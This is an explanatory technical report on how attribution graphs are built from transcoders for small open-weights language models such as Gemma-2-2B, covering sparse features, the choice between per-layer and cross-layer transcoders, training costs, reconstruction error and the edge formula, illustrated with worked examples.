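# Attribution graphs for next-token prediction in small open-weights language models: how to make them, read them and judge them

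## What an attribution graph is and what it is built from

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model takes to make one next-word prediction for one prompt. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms people can understand. Anyone can make an attribution graph in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, for the few small models it supports. These are open-weights models, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters.

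Suppose a user picks Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and enters "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The prompt appears along the bottom of the screen, one column per word or word fragment, and a few candidates for the next word appear at the top. In between are many small nodes joined by lines, with nodes from the model's early layers lower down and nodes from its late layers higher up. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), clicking a node shows which nodes contribute most to it, which nodes it contributes most to, and snippets of text on which it is most active. The user can name the node, pin it to a separate pane and group it with others that play the same part, gradually building a small, readable diagram in that pane.

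For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found arrows running from "Dallas" to a group of nodes labelled "Texas", and from there to a group labelled "say Austin". Other arrows went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas". The arrows are calculated, but the labels are interpretations that analysts supply after reading the texts on which the nodes are active.

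### From a prompt to one distribution over next tokens

Gemma-2-2B is a transformer, like nearly every current language model. A transformer first splits its input into tokens (words, word fragments, special characters) and looks up a vector for each, the token's embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe everything after that as a series of additions to this vector. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

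$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{h}, \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At position $i$, one head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern: they fix how much position $i$ draws from each position up to and including its own. The head's QK circuit (for "query" and "key") produces them by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at $j$. Its OV circuit ("output" and "value"), the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from $j$ once the weights are known. In the Dallas prompt, information about the state has to travel from the position of "Dallas" to the last position, where the model makes its prediction, and only attention can carry it there.

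The MLP works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it is a sum over neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function $g$, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds the scaled vector to the residual stream.

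After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With "Fact:" in front of the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues recorded probabilities of 0.441 for "Austin", 0.077 for "not", 0.053 for "the", 0.041 for "Texas" and 0.036 for "Fort". Each pass through the model gives probabilities only for the next token. To write a sentence, the model repeatedly appends a token and runs again, so a graph of one prediction covers one of these steps.

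Every component only adds to the residual stream, so a logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. This sum is already a kind of attribution, but it is coarse. A whole MLP takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so knowing that layer 20 raised the logit for "Austin" explains little. The graph needs finer units, and a way to handle the nonlinear operations on the way to the logits. There are three of these: the softmax that produces the attention pattern, the function $g$ in the MLPs, and the normalization step that rescales the residual stream before each block. The attention pattern and the rescaling factor can be fixed at their values on the prompt, which makes attention and normalization linear. The MLPs are harder to handle because they do much of the computation that the graph should explain.

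### Why neurons made poor units

Neurons, the obvious fine-grained unit, are difficult to use in a graph because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An arrow from such a neuron to "Austin" would be hard to read. Neuron activations are also seldom exactly zero, as Hanna and colleagues point out, so it is difficult even to say which neurons are active on a prompt.

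The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained one to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. They also warned that it was "very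 unclear" what to generalize to real networks.

A more recent experiment comes closer to a real language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to name than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell which texts activate it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons and 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Compression therefore produced polysemanticity in a model trained on real English, although the sparse model was built to have clean units to compress.

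Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs in the present sense, preferred features as the nodes. But they say that MLP neurons can be used instead and still give useful insights.

### Sparse features, and why transcoders supply them

To get features, researchers train a second, auxiliary network on the activations of the first. It has one hidden layer, much wider than the vector it reads, often by a factor of 32 or more:

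$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the input vector, $\tilde{h}'$ is the network's approximation of some target vector, and $f$ is a function whose outputs are never negative. Training rewards a close approximation and keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what makes it active. When the feature is active, it adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the output.

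Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing a person can name, and some plainly do. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token would activate one feature from the first layer of the small model GPT-2. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and most of them Polish or nearly so. The general definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions and did not commit to any of them. In an attribution graph, "feature" refers more narrowly to one unit of the trained auxiliary network, whether or not anyone manages to name what it stands for.

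A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that decomposes a representation into parts by reconstructing the activation vector it receives. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates the MLP's computation instead of decomposing a single representation.

An analyst tracing a circuit may want to know how an SAE feature before an MLP affects another after it. The path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The analyst can measure the effect on a given text, but the measurement holds only for that text, because each neuron's slope changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP drives some feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether an English surname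 would have had the same effect, or whether the later feature is inactive in some sentences where the Polish-surname feature is active.

Transcoder features avoid this because they replace the MLP. An earlier feature writes to the residual stream through its decoder vector, and a later feature reads from it through its encoder vector, with no MLP neurons in between. At a single token position, the direct connection between them is therefore the dot product of these two vectors, which is the same on every prompt, and its contribution is proportional to the earlier feature's activation. Ameisen and colleagues say that the features "bridge over" the MLP nonlinearities. Each feature still has a nonlinearity of its own, which determines whether a single number is large enough for the feature to count as active. The transcoder is also an approximation, and it may compute roughly the right output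 in a different way from the original MLP.

Transcoder features seem to be no harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, effectively a tie. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, automated the comparison and found a clearer gap in favor of transcoders. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to pick out the texts that activate the feature. For Gemma 2 2B, it was right 79.6% of the time with transcoders and 75.8% with SAEs. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the figures were 79.4% and 71.7%. These results are for "skip" transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output.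 The team tested plain transcoders only on a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Their features were also easier to describe than those of SAEs, but replacing the model's MLP output with the transcoder's output worsened its predictions somewhat more than using the SAE's. This is not too surprising, because an SAE receives as input the same MLP output that it has to reconstruct.

All of these scores measure whether people or models can describe a feature, not whether the feature corresponds to anything the model under study uses. Korznikov and colleagues could test that directly because the true units of their sparse model are known. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer and looked for the closest match to each true neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity, where 1 would be perfect recovery, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This is good evidence for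 ranking transcoders above SAEs, but weaker evidence that transcoders recover the units of an ordinary model. The MLP had the same form, width and sparsity as the transcoder trained to imitate it. That is about as favourable a setting as possible, and the match was still far from perfect.

### What the nodes and edges stand for

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- Token embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt. Everything in the graph starts from these or from error nodes.
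- Feature nodes, one for each transcoder feature that is active at a given position. A feature active on both "state" and "Dallas" appears twice.
- Error nodes, which hold whatever part of an MLP's output the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have no inputs and no label, so a path that leads back to one stops there.
- Logit nodes, one for each of the likeliest next tokens.

An edge is a signed number that measures the direct contribution of one node to another on this prompt, with the attention patterns and normalization held fixed. If a feature's only incoming edges are 4, 2.5 and −1, its input is 5.5 (leaving aside any constant term), and the feature is active if that exceeds its threshold. Negative edges can be as informative as positive ones. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues found basketball features with positive edges to the logit for "basketball"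 and negative edges to the logit for "football". An edge can also cross from one token position to another through the OV circuits of attention heads. Such an edge measures the contribution the heads carried over, but doesn't explain why they attended to that position.

An edge counts only the direct effect of one node on another. If Dallas features raise Texas features and these raise the Austin logit, the graph shows that route as two edges, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and the route adds nothing to the edge from Dallas to Austin. The edge values are exact for the version of the model in which transcoders and error nodes replace the MLPs. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, and it still needs to be tested by experiment.

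Other researchers use the term "attribution graph" for different objects. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses it for a graph whose nodes are only the tokens of the prompt and of the model's answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), each node is a token position at one layer. Neither kind of graph contains features. In this report, the term always means the feature-level graph.

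### How the method developed

Two research groups had already suggested transcoders when Dunefsky and colleagues became the first to make much use of them, in June 2024. They trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They then worked backwards from a chosen feature to the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated this step until they had a small circuit.

Anthropic published two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* set out the method on an 18-layer research model and described the core logic as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues. Its main change was a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. It contains the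 best-known examples, including the Dallas prompt and a rhyming couplet for which the model had candidate rhyme words active before it began the line. It also estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Outsiders could not run any of this on Claude, because its weights are not public. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer, a free library that let them do so on small open-weights models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the web interface. The first release supported Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma, it used existing transcoders from the Gemma Scope project.

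In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goofire and Google DeepMind published a joint account of their replications. EleutherAI had written a second open library, and Goodfire had built its own version to study how GPT-2 picks a number larger than a given one. The teams reproduced many of the original findings. Their causal graphs generally made sense, but had missing pieces and some parts that nobody could interpret. They also found that the mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and the first library had added support for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. By November it could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, once someone had trained a transcoder for every MLP in the model.

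## Choosing a model and the transcoders that stand in for its MLP layers

To make an attribution graph, the circuit-tracer library needs a model's weights and a transcoder for each of its MLPs. Hanna and colleagues ask anyone who adds a new set of transcoders to supply example texts for every feature. Without these texts, readers know a node only by its layer and number, such as "feature 3829 in layer 8", and can't give it a sensible name. To collect the texts, developers run the transcoder over a large dataset, sort each feature's activations into bands by strength and save a random sample of passages from each band. The passages from the top band are usually the most informative.

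Training a full set of transcoders takes far more computing power than using one, so most people choose a model that someone else has already trained a set for.

### Models with transcoders

Gemma-2-2B has the widest choice of transcoders. Its per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer, come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Hanna's team also trained two sets of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for it. The team trained one set of each kind for Llama-3.2-1B, and PLTs for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

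The largest addition since then is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes PLTs for every layer of all five Gemma 3 model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The PLTs for each layer come with about 16,000 or 260,000 features and a target of 10 or 100 active at a time. The team trained CLTs only for the two smallest models. Version 0.5.0 of the library by Hanna and colleagues, in a copy that another developer packaged, can load the Gemma 3 PLTs and also supports a CLT for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI.

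| Model | PLTs | CLTs | Where a user can make graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million features | Neuronpedia, free Colab, own GPU |
| Llama-3.2-1B | one set | 524,000 features | own GPU |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | one set per model | outside the library's list: 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B-Base | Neuronpedia (4B), own GPU |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Gemma Scope 2, base and instruction-tuned | outside the library's list: 270M and 1B | own GPU |
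| GPT-OSS-20B | none listed | one set | own GPU |

The Qwen3 CLTs in the table come from BlueLightAI (0.6B and 1.7B) and ByteDance (8B-Base). To load such a set into circuit-tracer, a user needs a public repository containing the weights, the example texts and a file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes. Some formats also need a short loading function.

Neuronpedia lists sparse autoencoders for newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but these cannot stand in for the MLPs.

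### What runs where

Neuronpedia makes graphs on demand for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It also provides feature descriptions written by a language model, which the local version of circuit-tracer lacks. For Qwen3-1.7B, Neuronpedia also offers a variant of the graphs with attention nodes, which a later section covers.

The free tier of Google Colab, a service for running Python code in a browser, provides a T4 graphics processor (GPU) with 15 GB of memory, plus 12.7 GB of ordinary memory. This is enough for Gemma-2-2B, including interventions, but that is the only model Hanna and colleagues offered there. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB for running Gemma-2-2B on a user's own machine, and up to 40 GB for larger models. The library requires the whole model to be on a single GPU and doesn't support the graphics hardware in Apple computers.

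A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model itself, but 15 GB is enough because circuit-tracer keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when it needs them. Memory use therefore stays close to that of the model. Gemma 3 runs only through NNSight, the second of the two packages that circuit-tracer can use to access a model's internals. Hanna and colleagues describe this route as experimental and slower, and it cannot move parts of the model off the GPU while it computes a graph. On a 15 GB card, Gemma-2-2B is probably the better starting point, even if a Gemma 3 model of similar size would be more interesting.

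### The equations

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. In the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues, each layer has one encoder, which turns $x^\ell$ into feature activations $a^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each feature has its own threshold, which training adjusts. The approximate MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ is then a sum over the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

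$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature in layer 3 of a 16-layer model has 14 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 16. They can all point in different directions, but the same activation multiplies each of them.

Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

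Here $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The penalty includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much an active feature can add to the penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly that amount levels off.

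A PLT is the special case in which every decoder to a later layer is zero, so that only one term of the sum remains:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell}\, a^\ell$$

The error at each layer now depends only on that layer's weights, so a developer can train PLTs one layer at a time but has to train all the layers of a CLT together. PLTs often have constant terms as well. McDougall and colleagues also provide versions of both types with a skip path, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x^\ell$.

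### What the extra decoders cost

In a model with $L$ layers, a PLT set has $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT has $L(L+1)/2$. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so its PLT set has 16 decoder matrices and its CLT has 136. With 65,536 features per layer and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, each matrix has about 134 million entries. Including encoders, the PLT set has 4.3 billion parameters and the CLT has 20.4 billion, while the model whose MLPs they imitate has little more than one billion. A CLT for a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-8B needs 666 decoder matrices.

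In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT of exactly this size for Llama-3.2-1B. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs), or 136 GPU-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 210 H100-hours, and that a larger run for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844. A university group could therefore train a CLT for a small model, but larger runs need far more compute.

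In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ByteDance's CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base on 3.2 billion tokens. Their fastest implementation took 0.355 seconds to process a batch of 8,192 tokens on 128 GPUs. At that speed, the whole run would take roughly 4,900 GPU-hours. They say the compute required kept them from going larger.

### How much of the model the transcoders reproduce

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the transcoder's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average MLP output. A score of 0% is perfect, and 100% is no better than guessing the average. Zhuo and colleagues got 27.1% for Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 features active per token across 36 layers. Draye and colleagues report 70–80% of variance explained for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, or 20–30% unexplained. In their Llama run, the number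 of active features fell below 100 within the first third of training.

The unexplained share averages about a quarter but varies widely between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed exactly 10 active features in each layer, it was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. This is a problem for anyone studying intermediate steps, which can easily fall in the middle layers. In the Gemma graph for Dallas, for example, the features that Hanna and colleagues grouped as "Texas" lie between layers 4 and 20 of 26. The Qwen figures also leave out tokens with extreme activations, which would have destabilized training. Almost all of these are the first token of a text, so it is unknown how well that CLT works on first tokens.

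Reconstruction error doesn't directly measure how much the missing part matters to the prediction. A more demanding test is to replace every MLP at once and run the model without correction. Each transcoder then receives input that earlier transcoders have distorted, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

Few results of this kind have been published for open models. One, for GPT-2, appears in the joint account of August 2025 by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. They replaced the MLP layers with a full set of PLTs with skip paths, which left 22.6% of variance unexplained, and compared the next-token probabilities with the original model's. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.33. Further training specifically to reduce this divergence brought it down to 0.20, but the graphs made from the retrained transcoders scored slightly worse, and the team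 dropped the idea.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT for their 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the two matched 50% of the time. They sampled prompts at random but kept only those for which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so that the easiest predictions couldn't inflate the result. Agreement rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. A 50% match is fairly low for a well-funded laboratory's best CLT, and there is little reason to expect the smaller open ones to do better on similar prompts.

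An attribution graph includes error nodes, so it doesn't rely on this uncorrected replacement. But the 50% figure suggests that features alone often fail to reproduce the model's prediction, so the error nodes in a graph may be important to the result.

### PLT or CLT

Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs outperformed PLTs with similar numbers of parameters on GPT-2, as measured by how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. They saw the same ordering on Llama-3.2-1B, though they describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse". CLTs also tend to give shorter paths and smaller graphs, but one criticism is that they do this by misrepresenting which layer does what. Later sections discuss both points.

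For many models, circuit-tracer offers only one kind of transcoder. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it offers both, and an important prompt is worth running with each. The two sets were trained separately on the same model, so a step that appears in both graphs is less likely to be a quirk of one set, though it could still be an artifact that both kinds share.

Two sets of transcoders of the same kind can also behave very differently. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to change the rhyme at the end of a line of verse by boosting one CLT feature and suppressing others. He used two CLTs for the same model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same target rhyme. The highest probability he reached for the new word was about 0.009 with one CLT and 0.0000015 with the other, a factor of roughly 6,000. Jacopin concludes that the strength of such effects depends on the transcoder rather than the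 model. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the results also depended heavily on which feature he boosted. With the more successful CLT, changing that one feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. Either way, a weak effect in an experiment with one feature from one CLT is poor evidence about the model.

### Training a new set

CLT-Forge covers the whole process, from training to example texts and automatic descriptions, and passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer to compute graphs. Before training, the developer has to decide whether to store the activations or recompute them as needed. These are the MLP inputs and outputs at every layer for hundreds of millions of tokens. For the Llama run, storing them would have taken about 20 terabytes, which Draye and colleagues reduced to around 4 by rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing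 them. They report that the rounding introduces an error of 12.5%.

EleutherAI's training library instead computes activations as it needs them. It focuses on Top-K transcoders, which keep the $K$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, replacing the threshold and the sparsity penalty. The developer can therefore choose the number of active features directly. With JumpReLU, that number depends on $\lambda$ in a way that is hard to predict, and finding a good $\lambda$ can take several runs.

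The evidence on whether JumpReLU or Top-K works better is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues got their best CLTs for GPT-2 with JumpReLU, though they warn that it needs more tuning and call Top-K a solid alternative. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU clearly worse, with 32.2% of variance unexplained even though it used 452 active features to Top-K's 360. In their JumpReLU run, 41% of the features were dead (inactive over roughly the last 8 million tokens), compared with about 3% for the Top-K versions. However, they used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's and never reached their target sparsity, so their result is better evidence of how easily JumpReLU training goes wrong than of how well JumpReLU works when training succeeds.

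Zhuo and colleagues' variant pools the features of all 36 layers, ranks them by activation times decoder length and keeps the top 360 for each token. Most of the middle layers ended up with 12 to 14 active features each, and the last layer with fewer than one on average. Compared with a fixed 10 per layer, this lowered the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1%. It fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the difficult layers 15 to 19 but rose in all of the last nine layers. Another variant, BatchTopK, sets one limit on active features for all the tokens in a training batch. Its unexplained variance was marginally lower during training, at 27.0%, but rose to 29.0% in normal use, when there is no batch to choose from and fixed thresholds are used instead.

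These differences are small, and adding features helps only modestly. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of features per layer cut the unexplained variance by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active features cut it by about 9%. If the trend for features per layer continued well beyond the range they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

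Lindsey and colleagues advise against making the transcoder as sparse as the final graph. They got the best results when they trained it to have 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted in the graph, then pruned the excess.

Skip paths are another option, but they can lower reconstruction error without improving the graphs. This happened with PLTs on GPT-2, perhaps because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama-3.2-1B, skip paths gave a modest advantage, and McDougall and colleagues also saw a benefit in a graph for one prompt on Gemma 3 1B. They shortened the training of their CLT by starting it from single-layer transcoders they had already trained, leaving out features that duplicated earlier ones.

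### Base-model transcoders on a chat model

Many models come in two versions: a base model, trained to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to answer users. The further training changes the weights, so a transcoder made for the base model imitates MLPs slightly different from those in the instruction-tuned model. The transcoder was also probably trained on few texts formatted as conversations. Gemma-2-2B's transcoders were made for the base model, and circuit-tracer includes a demonstration that applies them to the instruction-tuned one. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT was likewise made for the base version of Qwen3-8B.

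Transcoders trained on a base model may often work fairly well on its instruction-tuned version. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier DeepMind results in which sparse autoencoders mostly carried over from base to chat models. But they still trained their Gemma 3 transcoders further for the instruction-tuned versions, using user prompts from two public collections and the models' own answers. Carrying over an autoencoder for one layer is also easier than carrying over a transcoder for every layer, since a graph depends on all the transcoders at once.

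A bad fit between the transcoders and the chat model is easy to miss. Error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders get wrong, so the probabilities at the top of the graph match the chat model's however poor the transcoders are. To detect a bad fit, the user has to check how much of the graph comes from error nodes, ideally comparing it with a graph of a similar prompt on the base model. Large error nodes would be a warning sign, but small ones don't guarantee that a label based on the base model's example texts still fits. Gemma 3 is the safer choice for questions about chat behaviour if the user has enough GPU memory.

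## Computing the graph for one prompt

With circuit-tracer, a few lines of Python are enough to compute a graph:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(
    model=model,
    prompt="Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in",
)
graph.to_pt("dallas.pt")
```

The first call loads Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope transcoders, whose short name is "gemma". The second, `attribute`, computes the graph using the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues, and the last line saves it. `attribute` runs the model once, rewrites that run as a sum of simple parts, and works backwards from the most likely next tokens to find how much each part contributed to every later part.

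### The local replacement model

The computation starts with an ordinary run of the model on the prompt. Each transcoder reads the same input as the MLP it approximates, and the library records which features are active at each token position and how strongly. These inputs come from the original model, so an error in the layer 3 transcoder's output doesn't affect the layer 4 transcoder's input.

The library then subtracts each transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output to get an error vector. If an MLP's output at one position were just two numbers, 2.0 and 1.0, and the transcoder predicted 1.7 and 1.2, the error vector would be 0.3 and −0.2. Adding it back to the prediction would restore the true output. Each layer has one error vector per token position, so a ten-token prompt has 260 error nodes in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B.

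The remaining step is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalization. Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size, so doubling every entry leaves the result unchanged, which means the operation isn't linear. Fixing the divisor at, say, 12 makes it linear, because normalization then just divides by 12. Fixing the attention pattern makes an attention head linear too. Circuit-tracer runs on PyTorch, where `detach` freezes a value by marking it as a constant for the later gradient computation.

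Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. The local replacement model's output exactly matches the original model's, but only on this prompt, because the error vectors and frozen values would be wrong for any other. The match isn't evidence that the transcoders are accurate, because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss.

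### The edge formula

Take a feature $t$ that reads the residual stream at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. Its pre-activation $h_t$, the number that goes into ReLU or JumpReLU, is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream at that place. This residual stream is a sum of everything that tokens, error nodes and earlier features have written, either at the same position or at an earlier one from which an attention head copied it. With attention patterns and normalization frozen, each of these contributions travels independently of the others. The pre-activation therefore splits into one number per source, and these numbers are the edges:

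$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature. For tokens and error nodes, which have no activation, it is 1. The equation leaves out constant terms from biases, which don't belong to any node.

For per-layer transcoders, the weight is a product of three parts:

$$w_{s \to t} = \left(W_{\text{dec},s}\right)^{\top} J_{s \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

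The source writes its decoder vector, the matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how that vector is transformed on the way to the target, and the target's encoder vector determines how strongly the target responds to the result. If the source is a token or error node, its embedding or error vector replaces the decoder vector.

A cross-layer feature has several decoder vectors, so its weight is a sum over all the layers it writes to before the target reads:

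$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

One edge thus combines the effects of all these layers, and the graph doesn't show which of them mattered.

The matrix $J$ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes. Ameisen and colleagues compute it with a stop-gradient on all the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization factors, which treats them as constants. Without the stop at the MLPs, the edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" would also include the route through "Texas". With the stop-gradient, the source's output can reach the target only by staying in the residual stream or by passing through the OV circuits of attention heads.

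The Jacobian is a sum over all the paths made of such steps:

$$J_{s \to t} = \sum_{p}\ \prod_i \pi_{p,i}, \qquad \pi_{p,i} = \begin{cases} I & \text{residual stream} \\ \alpha^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h} & \text{attention head } h \end{cases}$$

At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged (the identity matrix $I$), or goes through one attention head. The head multiplies the vector by its OV matrix and by the attention weight $\alpha^h$ between the two positions. Any frozen normalization factors along the path also multiply the vector.

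In a model with eight heads per layer, a signal that stays at one position can pass through any of the eight heads or bypass them all at each layer. Over ten layers, that gives about 3.5 billion paths. A single backward pass through the frozen model sums the contributions of all these paths without listing them.

### A worked example

Take the invented prompt "The capital of the country containing Lyon is", and suppose that only three features are active:

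- "France", at the position of "Lyon", has an activation of 4. It gets 3.0 from the token "Lyon" and 1.0 from an error node.
- "Say a capital" has an activation of 3, all of it from the token "capital".
- "Say Paris", at the last position, has an activation of 5. It gets 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 from "France", 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from "say a capital" and 0.5 from a second error node.

The logit for "Paris" gets 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 from "say Paris" and 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 directly from "France".

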